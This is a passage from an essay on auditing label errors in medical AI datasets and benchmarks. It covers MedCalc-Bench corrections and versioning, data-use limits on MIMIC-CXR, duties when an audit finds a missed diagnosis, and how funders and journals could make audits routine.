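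Developers also have reasons to want an audit, which can show that a model is better than its published score. Leading language models scored much higher on MedCalc-Bench with the new labels, so a company that sells such a model has a good reason to want the labels checked. Developers who want hospitals to use their work have a weaker reason. Reinke and colleagues count more than 1,000 AI devices authorised in the United States since 2017, of which only six came through the panel for general and plastic surgery. They name inadequate validation as one cause of the slow uptake, alongside regulation, cost and hospital workflow, but bad labels are only part of inadequate validation.

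Requiring every dataset to publish an error rate would do more to remove the reputational penalty, because a missing figure would then look worse than a figure of 6%.

### Old scores and corrected labels

Researchers compare a new model with older ones by testing them on the same cases and labels. If someone corrects the labels, a score of 85% on the new labels and 68% on the old ones may reflect the same ability. Researchers who have spent years comparing models on one test set therefore have some reason not to change it.

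MedCalc-Bench shows how confusing corrections can be. In November 2025 its creators released versions 1.1 and 1.2, presenting each as a replacement for the original. In December they opened a separate collection called "MedCalc-Bench-Verified", without saying how they had verified it. Ye and colleagues found the release notes too general to show how the labels and the choice of cases had changed. Another team had meanwhile recommended removing 10.3% of the original test cases. Some users, apparently including Anthropic, kept using the original version.

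The need to compare new scores with earlier ones calls for careful versioning, but it is a poor reason to keep wrong labels. Scores on the old labels can be compared only as measures of agreement with those labels, so a model that copies their mistakes can outscore a better one.

The simplest remedy is to give every version a permanent number and report results on both sets of labels for a few years. Teams that have kept their models' answers can rescore them with almost no extra work. Ye and colleagues graded the same answers from the four language models against both sets, so the difference in scores could only come from the labels. They also published their new labels from before and after the physicians' review, so other researchers can see what the physicians changed.

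If an old model's answers are lost, the number of changed labels still limits how far its score can change. Suppose a model scored 90% on 1,000 cases and an audit changes 50 labels. Only those 50 answers can switch between right and wrong, so the corrected accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. A new model that scores 97% on the corrected labels is therefore better on this test set, but one that scores 93% may not be. For MedCalc-Bench, where more than a quarter of the labels changed, the range is too wide to be much use.

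Comparing scores before and after labels are corrected requires both versions of the dataset to contain the same cases. If cases are deleted or replaced, it is impossible to tell how much of a change in score came from the labels, so maintainers should keep disputed cases and mark them as disputed. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping questions that can't be answered from the patient's notes and changing their label to "not available". This changes the task slightly, because models must then be told that they can decline to answer.

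### Limits on access

Most researchers who use a public dataset had no part in making it. According to Rafferty and Rajan, neither the radiologists' reports nor the labelling software for ChestX-ray14 is public, so an outside auditor can have the X-rays read again but can't tell whether a wrong label came from the software or the report. Many public images also have a much lower resolution than the originals. If a radiologist can't find a small nodule on the reduced image, the label "nodule" may still be correct for the patient.

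Auditors often can't ask annotators what they meant, because datasets usually protect their identities. They can still audit individual annotators if each person's labels are published under a code. *MedFabric* did this with codes such as "annotator_a", so others can see whether one annotator was unusually strict without knowing who it was.

Terms of use can limit what auditors do with their results. PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data, provides MIMIC-CXR to researchers who accept its Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement. The agreement forbids users to share access to the data or try to identify a patient or an institution. An auditor therefore can't email a few puzzling X-rays to a colleague who hasn't signed the agreement, or put them on a public website to illustrate the errors.

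Publishing an error rate raises no such difficulty, since it reveals nothing about any patient. It is less clear whether a list of study numbers with corrected labels can be shared openly, because the list comes from restricted data even though it contains no images. The safest course is to publish the list on PhysioNet under the same restrictions, as Johnson and colleagues did with the original labels. This is slower than posting a file online, but it doesn't prevent an audit.

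The access problem is most serious when the images are missing or unreadable. Otherwise, an outsider can do part of the audit, and the dataset's creators, who hold the original records, could do the rest.

### When an audit finds a missed diagnosis

A reader who checks old scans may see a tumour that the original report didn't mention. Whether anyone has to tell the patient depends on what the reader found, how old the scan is and whether the patient can be traced.

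Most label errors are not missed diagnoses. When software misreads "no pneumonia", the patient's doctors still have the correct report. The doctors treating the patients may also have already known about many of the 1,011 enlarged hearts left out of the MIMIC-CXR reports. The X-rays date from 2011 to 2016, so a new finding would often come too late to matter.

Outside auditors of MIMIC-CXR couldn't contact a patient, because the data use agreement forbids them to identify patients. The agreement requires users to report any information that could identify someone, but it has no similar procedure for medical findings. An auditor who sees something alarming can still write to the maintainers, though they may not be able to trace the patient.

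A hospital that audits its own recent scans has a stronger duty, because it may be able to help the patient. If a scan from last month shows a possible lung cancer, correcting the label and doing nothing else would be hard to justify. But the research reading is not a diagnosis. The reader may have seen only one image, without the patient's history or later scans, and a false alarm can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. A clinician with access to the full record should therefore check the finding before anyone contacts the patient.

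Teams should settle this before the first reading. Their ethics application can list the findings that require action, name the person who will review them, and set a time limit. It should also state what the team will not do. For example, the physicians who answered real patients' online questions for *BanTMedQA* were told that their answers would not be used to advise the people who had posted the questions. A team could reasonably make the same choice for anonymous posts, but it would be harder to justify for patients at the team's own hospital.

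A strict duty could discourage audits. A hospital could avoid the duty by destroying the key that links scans to patients, or by not auditing at all. A rule limited to serious, treatable findings in recent scans would keep the burden small, because a team that reads 400 X-rays is unlikely to find many such cases.

### Making audits routine

Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues want an audit to become a separate stage of every project, before anyone trains a model. Journals could require this with little effort by adding a checklist item, but they see a study only when it is finished, which is too late to change how the team trained its model. Authors also follow checklists unevenly. *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a systematic review of 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, found no universal standard of high quality. It rightly says that researchers, journals, medical societies and regulators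 all have a role in enforcing better guidelines, but when so many bodies share responsibility, each can wait for the others to act.

Funders can act earlier, by requiring applications to include a budget for the audit. For a new dataset, the extra work is modest. *S-Chain* (2025), which describes a collection of 12,000 brain images, reports an estimated 600 hours of annotation by three physicians, or three minutes per image. If two more readers each checked 400 of the images at that pace, they would add 40 hours, or about 7%, to the work. Most studies reuse old datasets, however, so funders would also have to pay for audits of those.

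It would be wasteful for every team that uses MIMIC-CXR to hire its own radiologists. A dataset's maintainers could commission one large audit, publish the results for each finding and patient group, and let later studies cite it. Rafferty and Rajan's proposal for expert checks of representative subsets would suit this approach. Ye and colleagues similarly want benchmarks to be "living documents" that their maintainers keep correcting. But this maintenance would need funding after the original grant ends.

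Shared audits can also mislead. The 1.3% label sensitivity for enlarged hearts applies to an unusual group of patients, and a study of intensive-care patients that cited it would be badly wrong. Teams that use a different subset, definition or way of counting uncertain findings would still need a small check of their own.

Another proposal is to test models on a few shared sets with carefully checked labels. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) built one from the 1,000 X-rays that its 17 radiologists reviewed. It published 100 and kept another 100 secret for its own tests of AI models. Keeping them secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, so the society would have to arrange any audit itself.

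How the RSNA chose its cases is a larger problem. Radiologists saw labels that language models had extracted from the reports, and could fully agree, mostly agree or disagree with them. At least two of the three radiologists fully agreed with the labels on only 381 of the 1,000 X-rays, and all 200 final cases came from these. The labels are probably good, but the set leaves out many of the X-rays on which the report, the software and the radiologists differed, so a model may score higher on it than in a hospital. The set is also small. If a model is right on 90 of the 100 secret cases, its true accuracy on similar cases could be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

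The greatest danger of making audits compulsory is that teams will do them as a formality. A team could check 50 positive labels, show the readers the existing labels and report that 96% were correct. This would satisfy a checklist that required only that an audit be done, but it could not detect disease that the labels had missed. Journals could make this harder by requiring teams to report the number of labels checked in each class, the sampling method, whether the readers were blinded, and each reader's answers.

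Journals should also avoid setting a maximum error rate. If they reject a paper with 10% wrong labels and accept one with 4%, researchers have a reason to choose lenient readers and easy cases for their audits. An audit that finds 10% wrong labels has served its purpose if the team publishes that rate and its recomputed results.
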